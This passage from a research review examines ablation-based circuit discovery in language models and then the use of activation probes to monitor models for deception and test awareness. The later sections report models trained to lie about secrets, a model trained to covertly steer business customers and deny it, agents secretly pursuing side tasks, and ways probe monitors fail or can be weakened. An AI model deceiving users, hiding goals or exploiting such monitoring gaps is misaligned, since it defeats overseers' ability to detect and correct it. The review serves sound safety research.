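The table doesn't show what each head contributes in the intact model. Both might contribute, or B might do nothing until A is missing. If B is idle, researchers can still find A by its large direct effect, but B is much harder to find. Gong and colleagues proved that a completely idle backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant head if researchers measure each head only in the intact model. The two heads can have the same activation, the same effect when removed and the same influence on the output when nudged slightly.

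The same thing happens in real models, though less tidily. In GPT-2 Small, Gong and colleagues found that removing the three name movers and their eight backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

### What an ablation can establish

Researchers make several different claims about circuits, and ablations support some of them much better than others:

- A circuit is sufficient if the behaviour survives when researchers ablate everything else.
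- It is necessary if the behaviour disappears when they ablate the circuit and leave everything else alone.
- It is unique if no other circuit passes the same tests.
- It is how the model does the task if the model relies on it in normal runs, and it works in the way the researchers describe.

With two interchangeable heads, these claims come apart.

| Proposed circuit | Sufficient? | Necessary? | Contains no spare parts? |
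|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | Yes |
| A and B | Yes | Yes | No |

No circuit here passes all three tests. Researchers usually look for the smallest sufficient circuit, which could be either A or B, and an automated search may choose between them almost by accident. One widely used algorithm, ACDC, starts with the whole network and deletes any connection whose removal barely changes the output. It therefore deletes whichever of A and B it tests first, and the other then becomes essential.

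Passing these tests also doesn't show how the model normally does the task. A circuit containing only B is sufficient for the task even if B is idle in the intact model.

### The number of combinations

Testing heads jointly would expose the problem, but the number of tests grows quickly with the number of heads. Pythia-410M has 384 heads (24 layers of 16), and Pythia-12B has 1,440 (36 layers of 40).

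| | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single heads | 384 | 1,440 | 3.75 times |
| Pairs | 73,536 | 1,036,080 | 14 times |
| Groups of three | 9.4 million | 497 million | 53 times |

Testing components in pairs may not be enough. The name movers and their backups in GPT-2 Small total 11 heads, and there are about 9 quadrillion ways to choose 11 of that model's 144 heads. Connections outnumber heads, and Makou and colleagues count 80,581 of them in Pythia-410M, which gives more than 3 billion pairs.

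But a model with more parameters doesn't always have more parts. The 1-billion-parameter Pythia has 128 heads, a third as many as the 410-million-parameter model, because it has fewer, wider layers.

### Different circuits that do the same thing

Makou and colleagues tested how much the circuit that researchers find depends on chance. They used a simple copying task in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated tokens, then A B C again, and has to predict D. They made four versions of the task that differed in how often their tokens appeared in the training data, and a fifth that mixed tokens from the other four. They ran ACDC three times on each version in five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

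The circuits looked different. In the largest model, two circuits from separate runs on tokens of the same frequency had an average overlap of 0.385, where

overlap = connections in both circuits / connections in at least one of them

This means that two circuits of equal size share about 56% of their connections. Circuits for tokens of different frequency overlapped slightly less, which could suggest that models process rare and common words differently.

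But the circuits were almost interchangeable. A circuit from one run was about as accurate on another run's test data as on its own. Connections found only in the circuits for one frequency improved accuracy on the other frequencies 81% to 97% as much as on their own. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core of connections found in at least three of the five versions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. When the researchers swapped activations between rare and common tokens in those models, the output followed the swapped-in activation at least 94% of the time.

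These tests could have missed real differences, so the researchers trained small models to use two separate rules. A cue at the start of the prompt signalled whether to copy from the prompt or recall a memorised answer. In the six models where ablations confirmed that the rules used different parts, circuits for the two rules overlapped much less, and connections specific to one rule didn't help with the other. This makes it more likely that the copying circuits were equivalent.

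A common way to evaluate circuits would have hidden much of this variation. Suppose a head sends its output to 50 later components, but a circuit includes only three of those connections. A strict test keeps the three and ablates the other 47. A looser test, which Makou and colleagues say most studies use, keeps all 50 because the head belongs to the circuit. For the connections that appeared in all five versions of the task, the looser test raised measured accuracy by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest.

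The results show that ACDC doesn't find a unique circuit, but they don't establish that the models contain backup pathways. Makou and colleagues distinguish three possible sources of variation: the search may be unstable, several small circuits may pass the same tests, and the model may have several independent ways to do the task. They found direct evidence for the first two, but their results are only consistent with the third. Testing the third would require ablating several of the circuits together, as in the two-head example.

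Stronger evidence of non-uniqueness comes from networks small enough to search exhaustively. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained tiny networks on simple logical functions and listed every candidate explanation. Several circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Starting from a proposed algorithm and looking for it in the network didn't give a unique explanation either. Different algorithms passed the causal tests, and one algorithm could match different parts of the same network. According to Makou and colleagues, the number of valid explanations grew dramatically with the size of these networks.

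### One circuit that does two things

The opposite mistake is also possible. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) mixed two unrelated tasks, adding numbers and remembering which object was in which box, and searched for one circuit. They scored each circuit by its faithfulness, which is 1 if the circuit matches the full model and 0 if it does no better than a model with the circuit's parts ablated.

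| Circuit found in Llama-3.1-8B | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| From addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| From boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| From an equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit passed both tests, but 98% of its connections came from one or both of the separate circuits. A researcher who saw only its high scores might have concluded that the model used a single mechanism for both tasks.

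Rai and colleagues then varied the wording, difficulty or subject matter within a single task. Of 136 pairs of variants, only 43 had circuits that worked on each other's examples. In another 86, only one of the two circuits worked on the other variant's examples, and in seven, neither did. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for recalling the first of several objects had a faithfulness of 0.93 on questions about that object, but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

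Neither a circuit's appearance nor its faithfulness shows how many mechanisms a model has. Testing each circuit on the examples used to find the others is more informative, but a failure to transfer is still ambiguous, because two circuits might share most of a mechanism and differ in one step.

### Searches that found no backup

Some behaviours seem to have little redundancy. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) studied how models distinguish people from inanimate things. For example, the next word should be a person, such as "engineer", after "The bridge was inspected by the", but something like "storm" after "The bridge was flooded by the". The researchers compared the average logits of hundreds of nouns of each kind in GPT-2 Small and in three newer models with 3 or 4 billion parameters.

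Punzo and colleagues found a circuit in each of four models. Ablating the 20 highest-ranked connections reduced faithfulness from 1 to below 0.1 in all four, while ablating other groups of 20 did much less damage. To look for backups, they searched the rest of the network for a new circuit, first after deleting the top 20 connections and then after deleting the whole original circuit. Neither search found a strong replacement.

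This is good evidence against a complete spare circuit, but it doesn't rule out backups for individual steps. One of the most important connections carries the input into the first MLP layer. If later components depend on what that layer computes, removing the connection would also disable any backups among them. Punzo and colleagues also warn that their circuits aren't necessarily complete or unique, and that a different measure or kind of ablation might identify other circuits.

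Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, reached a similar result for a different behaviour. They asked two models with about 3 billion parameters to answer factual questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 99, then looked for the connections that made the models report high confidence in wrong answers. Removing 3,000 connections, less than 0.6% of the total, eliminated 74% to 79% of the models' preference for high ratings over low ones. Other pathways could account for the remaining preference, but they didn't make up for most of the loss.

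Zhao and colleagues also compared separate and joint removals. In one test on Qwen2.5-3B, the effects of removing the ten most important components separately added up to about 20.3 logits, while removing all ten together had an effect of only 8.5. With two interchangeable heads, the joint effect is larger than the sum. It is smaller when parts work in a chain, because breaking any link stops the signal and breaking a second adds nothing:

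| | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either head is enough | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| The model needs both heads | 3 | 3 | 3 | −3 |

A model can have both arrangements at once, so the total for ten components shows only which arrangement dominates. In this case, researchers who removed components one at a time would have exaggerated the components' importance instead of missing it.

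### Does size make it worse?

Larger models usually have more combinations of parts to test, but that doesn't mean more of those parts can replace each other. The copying experiment offers some evidence on this.

| Pythia model | Heads | Connections | Overlap between repeated searches | Accuracy kept by connections found in all five versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 48 | 1,324 | 0.795 | 71% |
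| 160M | 144 | 11,467 | 0.589 | 67% |
| 410M | 384 | 80,581 | 0.446 | 53% |
| 1B | 128 | 10,009 | 0.478 | 45% |
| 1.4B | 384 | 80,581 | 0.385 | 14% |

The last column compares the shared connections with the full circuits. The circuits found by different searches generally overlapped less in larger models, as expected if those models had more interchangeable routes. The exception is the 1-billion-parameter model, which has relatively few connections, so the number of connections probably explains some of the trend.

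The most useful comparison is between the 410-million and 1.4-billion-parameter models, which have the same numbers of layers, heads and connections. The larger model's circuits were less consistent. However, the researchers chose a different cutoff for deleting connections in each model, and the larger model's circuits kept a smaller share of the connections (2.8%, compared with 4.4% for the smaller model). Pruning more connections could itself make the searches disagree.

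Earlier work suggested that a general explanation of a circuit might still hold when its exact components change. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) tracked how Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters learned tasks including the Mary and John sentence. Abilities tended to appear after about the same amount of training text in models of different sizes. According to Makou and colleagues, the paper analyzed circuits in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and found that the algorithm remained stable while the components carrying it out varied. They add that it compared circuits by their heads but did not test whether the structural differences mattered.

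The results from larger models don't show a clear trend either. In Rai and colleagues' tests, circuits worked in both directions for 3 of 10 pairs of variants in GPT-2 Small, 14 of 60 in Qwen2.5-7B and 26 of 66 in Llama-3.1-8B. These models come from different families, and the researchers couldn't use every task on every model. On the Mary and John sentence, larger Pythia models repaired less of the damage from ablation overall, so ablations might hide less of a head's importance in those models.

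Researchers may also get more consistent explanations by studying directions in activation space instead of individual heads. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, looked for directions that both varied strongly between inputs and affected the answer. In each of six models, from GPT-2 Small to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, a single direction controlled whether the model chose a singular or plural verb. Removing it made the model worse at agreement, and reversing it made the model prefer the wrong verb. Removing a direction deletes a signal whichever heads wrote it, provided later layers don't write it again. But this doesn't show which heads computed the signal, so the explanation is less detailed than a circuit.

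Schiffman also found that redundancy can grow while model size stays fixed. In small models that learned a form of clock arithmetic, the part of the activation space that carried the task grew from about 15 to 50 dimensions as training continued. The number of dimensions sufficient for the task barely changed, but researchers had to remove many more to destroy the ability.

The likely cause is weight decay, which penalises the squares of a model's weights during training. Suppose the task needs a total strength of 1. If one part supplies all of it, the penalty is 1² = 1. If ten equally useful parts supply 0.1 each, the penalty is 10 × 0.1² = 0.1. Weight decay therefore favours spreading the strength across many parts. When Schiffman turned it off after the models had learned the task, the representation stayed compact. If language models behave the same way, how developers train a model could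 affect its redundancy as much as its size does.

### Repeating the search and varying the dose

The simplest precaution is to search for a circuit several times and keep only the connections that appear in most of the results. Makou and colleagues recommend at least three searches, and five or more for models with at least a billion parameters. This removes much of the noise but takes a lot of computing. Their 75 circuits took about 736 hours on graphics processors, and their largest model had only 1.4 billion parameters. Repeated searches also miss any backup that is idle in all of them.

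Researchers can learn more by weakening parts gradually. Suppose the score in the two-head example is three times the combined strength of A and B, capped at 3. The score is 3 when both heads are at full strength, still 3 when both are at half strength, and 1.5 when both are at a quarter. A flat stretch followed by a drop suggests spare capacity, which researchers would miss if they compared only "on" and "off".

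Gupta and colleagues did something similar in GPT-2 XL by removing more and more of the heads that retrieve "Mary". When they removed the most heads, the direct contributions lost exceeded the model's whole preference for "Mary", yet the model still preferred the right name on average.

Each level of weakening requires another run, and researchers still have to decide which parts to weaken together. The shape of the response can also be ambiguous, because components that counteract a head gradually soften the damage from weakening it, even if no other head can perform its function.

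### Removing one part to find its backup

Conditional co-ablation, which Gong and colleagues introduced in July 2026, is a more direct way to find backups. Researchers first remove a set of heads they already know to be important. They then remove each remaining head in turn and check whether its removal matters more than it did in the intact model. In the two-head example, if researchers already know about A:

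growth for B = effect of removing B without A − effect of removing B with A present = 3 − 0 = 3

An irrelevant head scores 0 − 0 = 0. A head that matters equally in both conditions also scores zero, so the method separates backups from heads that are simply important. It measures changes in the probabilities of all possible next tokens, so researchers don't need to know the right answer.

The method needs two runs per candidate head plus two reference runs, for a total of 284 with the 141 candidates in GPT-2 Small. In a model with 1,440 heads, it would take fewer than 3,000 runs for each known set, while testing every pair would take more than a million. Gong and colleagues proved that the change in a head's effect is the sum of all its interactions with the removed set, including those that involve three or more heads.

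They tested the method on the eight backup heads that Wang and colleagues had found. It ranked a backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they removed other groups of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, which suggests that the ranking depends on which heads are missing and not just on the amount of damage.

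The selected heads also did some of the repair. When the researchers removed the name movers and held the eight highest-ranked heads at their normal outputs, the score fell by another 0.90, compared with 0.27 when they held eight random heads instead.

When researchers know the right answer, an older approach that ranks heads by how much their direct effect on that answer changed can do slightly better, putting the backup first 97% of the time. Conditional co-ablation is more useful where no such measure exists, but the evidence for it is weaker outside the Mary and John circuit. Its rankings agreed with a separate measure of repair in 11 of 12 tests covering four kinds of head, but the average correlation was only 0.12. It still helped complete circuits in eight other models, where the heads it added worked better than random ones.

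The main limitation is that researchers have to supply the first set of heads, and they may not know where to start if A and B both look unimportant in the intact model.

### Testing many combinations at once

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) approached the problem by dividing up a model's weights instead of its heads. They split each weight matrix into many simple pieces, each reading one direction in the activations and writing one direction. A second network learned to predict which pieces the model needed for each token. The other pieces had to be removable in any combination, wholly or partly, without changing the output much.

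Requiring the answer to stay the same under every combination of removals is stricter than removing all the apparently unnecessary pieces at once. Suppose one piece adds 1 to a logit and another subtracts 1. Removing both changes nothing, so they would look unnecessary in a single joint test, but removing either one alone changes the answer.

The requirement also prevents researchers from dismissing both heads in the two-head example, since removing them together destroys the behaviour. But it doesn't make the explanation unique, because either head can be removed if the other stays, so keeping only A or only B would meet the requirement.

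No one could test every combination of thousands of pieces, so Bushnaq and colleagues tried random combinations during training and used an optimiser to search for especially damaging ones. They applied the method to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters and found about 10,000 active pieces, of which the model needed an average of 205 for each token.

The explanation loses some of the model's ability. The original model had a prediction error of 2.71 on new text. Removing random combinations of unneeded pieces raised the error to 2.84, a level the original model had reached after about 27% of its training. Keeping only the pieces with any predicted importance raised it to 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12% of its training.

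The decomposition was also vulnerable to an optimised search for damaging combinations. After 20 steps, the predictions differed from the original model's by 0.83 on a standard measure (KL divergence), and after 160 steps by more than 25. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete resistance to such searches is necessarily desirable, but that view leaves open which combinations an explanation has to survive. Applying the method to a model hundreds of times larger would be a much harder test.

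### Training models with fewer connections

Another option is to train a model that is easier to take apart. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) gradually forced most of a model's weights to zero during training, leaving only about one in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron could therefore connect to only a few others, which discouraged the model from spreading a concept across many parts.

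On 20 simple tasks involving Python code, the circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. One circuit, with nine connections, determined whether quoted text was closed with a single or double quotation mark. An early layer detected the opening mark and its type, and a later attention head copied the type to the end.

Gao and colleagues checked that their circuits were sufficient by ablating everything else, and necessary by ablating only the circuits. They also found that a circuit for counting nested brackets averaged a signal over the whole text, and predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and make the model close the brackets wrongly. The model did make this mistake, as did ordinary models of similar ability. A successful prediction like this is better evidence of how a model works than another ablation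 on the original examples.

Sparse training doesn't remove all redundancy. In a few cases, Gao and colleagues merged parts by hand that seemed to do the same job. Increasing the total number of weights while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed made the models both more capable and easier to interpret, so size can help when developers design for it. But the models are extremely inefficient to train and run, and the researchers had difficulty keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones.

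Researchers have begun training sparse models alongside existing ordinary ones, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. This could let them study a simpler model instead of the original, but a backup pathway in the original might have no counterpart in the sparse version.

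## Whether larger models are easier to monitor by reading activations

A probe doesn't change a model's activations, so later layers have nothing to compensate for. Compensation might make large models harder to steer or to explain by ablation, but it doesn't interfere with monitoring in the same way. When several parts of a model carry the same information, removing one has little effect, but a probe can read all of them, so the redundancy could even help monitoring.

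Developers increasingly need to monitor models by reading their activations. The usual approach is to read what a model writes, including its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could become less effective as AI develops.

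### Reading several copies

Suppose a model stores a signal in n places. Each copy averages 0 when the model is honest and 1 when it is deceptive, with random noise of standard deviation σ. A probe averages the copies and reports deception if the result is above 0.5. If the noise in each copy is independent,

noise in the average = σ / √n

If the noise in any two copies has a correlation of ρ, then

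noise in the average = σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

The table shows how often the probe is right when σ is 1.

| Copies | Independent noise | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 69% |
| 4 | 84% | 74% |
| 16 | 98% | 75% |

If the noise is independent, a probe that loses 12 of 16 copies is still right 84% of the time. With correlated noise, extra copies soon stop helping, and accuracy never rises above 76%. Real activations are probably closer to the correlated case. Readings from neighbouring layers share much of their noise because they come from the same residual stream, and an unusual prompt could shift all the copies in the same direction.

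Averaging can also fail when most of the readings come from harmless text, which dilutes the signal. This is why Kramár and colleagues' averaging probe missed almost all of the harmful requests they placed inside prompts of about 900,000 tokens.

Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) found some evidence in *Caught in the Act* that larger models store more copies of the signal for deception. They trained a classifier to detect deceptive arguments, removed the direction it used from the recorded activations, and repeated the process on what was left. They found about 20 usable directions in a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters and nearly 100 in one with 14 billion. This suggests that the signal is harder to erase from larger models. But a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model also had nearly 100, so size isn't the only factor. The directions might also represent different things that accompany deception,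 such as a persuasive tone, instead of being copies of one signal.

### Superposition and width

A wider residual stream could also make each concept easier to read. A vector of m numbers has room for only m directions at right angles to one another, but far more that are nearly at right angles. Models seem to use these to represent more concepts than they have dimensions, which researchers call superposition. This causes interference, where a probe for one concept also picks up a little of every other active concept whose direction overlaps with it.

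If the directions are random, the square of the overlap between any two averages 1/m. With k other concepts active at a strength of 1,

noise from interference ≈ √(k/m)

With 50 other concepts active, the noise is about 0.22 in a stream of width 1,024 and 0.11 in one of width 4,096. The reduction in noise disappears if the number of active concepts also quadruples, which could happen if larger models represent more information about each text.

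*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu et al., 2025) connects this to the tendency of larger models to predict text better. In its simplified model, prediction error was inversely proportional to width when many features overlapped. Four families of language models roughly followed the same pattern. A review, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), gives the fitted exponent as 0.91 ± 0.04, where exact inverse proportion would be 1. It adds that overlap was measured in the part of the model that scores output tokens, so the measurements don't show what happens in the rest of the network. The case for reduced interference in the middle layers, which most probes read, is therefore still mostly theoretical.

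Less interference on average also doesn't guarantee a good probe for a particular concept. Bhattarai and Alhanai simulated activations in which they knew a concept's true direction. The separation between two groups of examples correlated strongly with how accurately the examples revealed that direction (rank correlation 0.91), but hardly at all with the largest overlap between directions (−0.01). The choice of training examples may therefore matter as much as the model's width.

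### Truth and test awareness

Marks and Tegmark found early evidence that size helps. In Llama 2, truth had a more consistent direction in the 70-billion-parameter model than in the 13-billion one. Even in the smaller model, probes often worked on new kinds of questions. *How well do truth probes generalise?*, an online post, compared many ways of building a probe for its chat version. On unfamiliar datasets, 36% of these methods achieved more than 80% of the accuracy of a probe trained directly on those datasets, and the best achieved 92%.

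The evidence on test awareness is less consistent. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) built probes to distinguish test prompts from ordinary use in 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They measured performance with AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. They found that the signal grew with model size as a power law, but they had excluded Qwen models, which didn't fit the trend. One reason for the exclusion was that those models might have seen the test data during training.

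Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, repeated the experiment with more model sizes per family and found no sign that the Qwen models had memorised the test. The table also shows how often each model answered correctly when Manek asked it directly whether a prompt was a test.

| Model | AUROC of best probe | Depth of best layer (0 = first, 1 = last) | Accuracy when asked |
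|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 0.33 | 56% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.791 | 0.96 | 49% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.792 | 0.97 | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.690 | 0.56 | 59% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.754 | 0.02 | 62% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.730 | 0.03 | 59% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 0.89 | 77% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 0.98 | 61% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 0.30 | 51% |

As the models get larger, the signal rises and then falls in Qwen and steadily weakens in Gemma, so test awareness is not always easier to read in larger models. Both studies also chose the best layer using the test questions. Deeper models have more layers to choose from, and so more chances to get a high score by luck, which would exaggerate any benefit of size.

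Manek suggests that the best layer comes earlier in larger models because they represent the idea of a test more abstractly. The result for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen has a simpler explanation. Its best layer was the first of 48, and Manek recorded the activations before that layer's attention heads had moved any information between tokens. Each position then represented only its own token, so the probe could detect which words a prompt contained but not what they meant together.

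### Deception in small and large models

Boxo and colleagues found that probes for deceptive arguments did no better than chance in models with 1.5 billion parameters and were 70% to 80% accurate in models with 7 billion or more. Probes on a 7-billion-parameter model trained to reason were more than 90% accurate. Part of the improvement may come from the arguments themselves, because each model wrote its own and the larger models were better at arguing for a wrong answer when told to.

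Cooney, Africa and Irving compared 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters in *Did you lie?* (2026). They told the models to lie or be honest about general-knowledge questions that the models could answer correctly. One probe, based on earlier work at Apollo Research, averaged its score over the answer. Another read the activations when the model replied yes or no to the question "did you lie in the last message?". The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers not flagged as lies.

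| Family | Parameters | Answer probe | Follow-up probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 4B, 8B, 14B, 32B | 0.64, 0.74, 0.87, 0.74 | 0.68, 0.69, 0.80, 0.76 |
| Qwen3.5 | 4B, 27B, 35B, 122B | 0.89, 0.95, 0.88, 0.86 | 0.82, 0.93, 0.88, 0.92 |
| Gemma 3 | 12B, 27B | 0.74, 0.81 | 0.72, 0.78 |
| gpt-oss | 20B, 120B | 0.75, 0.80 | 0.74, 0.72 |

Across all the models, accuracy rose with an index of general capability. Within model families, it rose with size in some cases but not others. The answer probe scored 0.84 on both Llama-3.3-70B and Kimi K2.6, which has about a trillion parameters. Capability may therefore predict accuracy better than parameter count does, since newer models are often more capable than older ones of the same size.

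*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer benefit from model size. The researchers trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts, using activations from six layers, and tested them on AI agents secretly carrying out a second task. After each agent action, the researchers added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" to a copy of the transcript and compared the probe's scores for "yes" and "no".

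In both the Qwen3.5 and Nemotron-3 families, almost every probe improved with model size, and every probe did far worse on the smallest model. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. But larger models may also need better probes. On Kimi K3, averaging simple linear probes from separate layers gave an AUROC of 0.89, while two designs that combined information across layers and tokens reached 0.98.

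These results suggest that very small models are hard to monitor for deception, while size makes less difference among larger ones. Performance also depends on how researchers train the probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes were still improving when the training data ran out, so a poor result on a large model might be due to too little data.

### Models trained to lie

Cooney and colleagues also trained models to have a secret and deny it. One model assumed that the user was a woman and used feminine word endings in French, but claimed not to know the user's gender. The researchers kept only cases where the model's written reasoning showed that it was concealing something.

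| Probe | Balanced accuracy, told to lie | Balanced accuracy, trained to lie | AUROC, told to lie | AUROC, trained to lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Follow-up probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

The answer probe's balanced accuracy fell almost to chance, but its AUROC stayed well above 0.5. It still tended to score lies higher than honest answers, but the threshold the researchers had set on ordinary text no longer separated them. A monitor can therefore fail on a new kind of deception even when the activations still contain a useful signal.

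Hollinsworth and colleagues tested seven of Cooney and colleagues' models and one of their own. Their best probe design had an AUROC above 0.90 on five of the eight, so the earlier failure was probably due in part to the probes used. However, its median AUROC across all eight was 0.908, about the same as the 0.913 they got without a probe, by comparing the model's probabilities of answering "yes" and "no" when asked whether it had been truthful.

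### The cost of false alarms

A probe with a high AUROC can still miss most deception at the strict thresholds monitors have to use. The thresholds must be strict because nearly all traffic is harmless. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for falsified claims by replaying the actions of Gemini agents through a smaller open model and reading its activations. The probe's AUROC was 0.979, but it caught only 56.8% of deceptive transcripts when it flagged 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% when it flagged 1%.

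Suppose these rates applied to a million transcripts, of which 100 were deceptive. The stricter threshold would catch about 19 of the 100 and raise about 10,000 false alarms. The looser one would catch about 57 and raise about 20,000.

Small choices in setting the threshold can also change the results considerably. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in a 2025 paper that deception probes on Llama-3.3-70B caught at least 96% of deceptive answers with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues found that the released code had set the threshold using scores for individual tokens instead of whole answers. Correcting this lowered the share of deceptive answers caught to 73.2%.

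At a 1% false-alarm rate on Qwen3.5-397B, Hollinsworth and colleagues' best probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than a monitor that read the transcript. But they set the threshold using the same transcripts on which they tested the probe, whereas a developer would have to set it in advance. They acknowledge that false alarms could be a problem in real use.

### Probes in deployed systems

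Developers can tolerate more false alarms from a probe if a more expensive monitor checks what it flags. In January 2026, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, described a system of this kind at Anthropic that looks for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons:

1. A linear probe checks every exchange.
2. If the probe finds an exchange suspicious, a second stage combines a probe with a separate language model.
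3. The system blocks the exchange only if the second stage also flags it.

In a trial on real traffic, the full system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for Anthropic's earlier system. It used less than a fortieth of the computing power of an intermediate version without probes. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts, no one found a single method that got detailed answers to all eight test questions about weapons. *ai safety at the frontier paper highlights of january 2026* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have deployed systems in which a probe does the first check.

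Kramár and colleagues' results show why the design of the probe matters. All the probes in this table trained only on short prompts.

| How the probe combines tokens | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 15.31% | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| Highest-scoring window of 10 tokens | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |

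Using only the highest-scoring tokens avoids dilution, but a very long prompt has more harmless tokens that could score highly by accident. Averaging scores over short windows reduces that risk. The window probe still missed 42.46% of attacks that another model had disguised as stories.

Neither company compared models of different sizes, so these systems show that probes can work on frontier models, but not that they work better on larger ones. Detecting a request for a weapon is also easier than detecting a lie, because the request is usually present in the text, while a lie can look exactly like an honest answer.

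### What the probe is responding to

A probe can find information that the model doesn't use. In Manek's tests, the strongest signal came from the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, with an AUROC of 0.873, but that model was right only 51% of the time when asked whether a prompt was a test. In Billa's tests, a classifier also worked at layers where steering had no effect. An unused signal can still be good enough for monitoring if it reliably accompanies the behaviour. But it may stop doing so in a new situation, and the model's behaviour would give no sign of the change.

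Larger models also represent more things that resemble what a probe is meant to detect. A probe for lying might respond to fiction, role play, an unpopular opinion or a discussion of fraud. Hollinsworth and colleagues controlled for this by comparing two models that gave the same denial of having a hidden goal, only one of which was telling the truth. The transcripts had the same structure, so the wording couldn't reveal the answer. The probe still distinguished the models with an AUROC of 0.995, which is strong evidence that it was detecting something about the model itself.

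The same probes could miss a hidden goal when the context changed. The researchers trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional company, deny doing so, and behave normally with users of the free version. The probe caught 94% of the false denials to business customers but flagged only 2% of the same denials to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not represent itself as having the goal when it talks to free users. If so, the probe was right not to flag the denials to free users as lies, but a safety tester using the free version would have learned nothing about the goal.

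Training a model against a probe can also make the probe less informative, because training may remove the signal without removing the behaviour.

The hardest limitation to overcome is that no one has a large collection of transcripts in which a highly capable model lies to protect dangerous goals of its own. Hollinsworth and colleagues' dataset consists mostly of artificial conversations, and only 5.5% of its transcripts include reasoning. Cooney and colleagues point out that testing a lie detector is also partly circular, because researchers must first show that the model believes something other than what it said, which is itself a form of lie detection. Their tests therefore leave out any lie that no existing method can identify, and a larger model might tell more of these lies.

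Translating activations into ordinary language can reduce the need for labels. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The descriptions revealed cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 recognised a test without mentioning it. But the training rewards a description for helping to rebuild the activation, not for being true, so the researchers had to check these findings with other methods.
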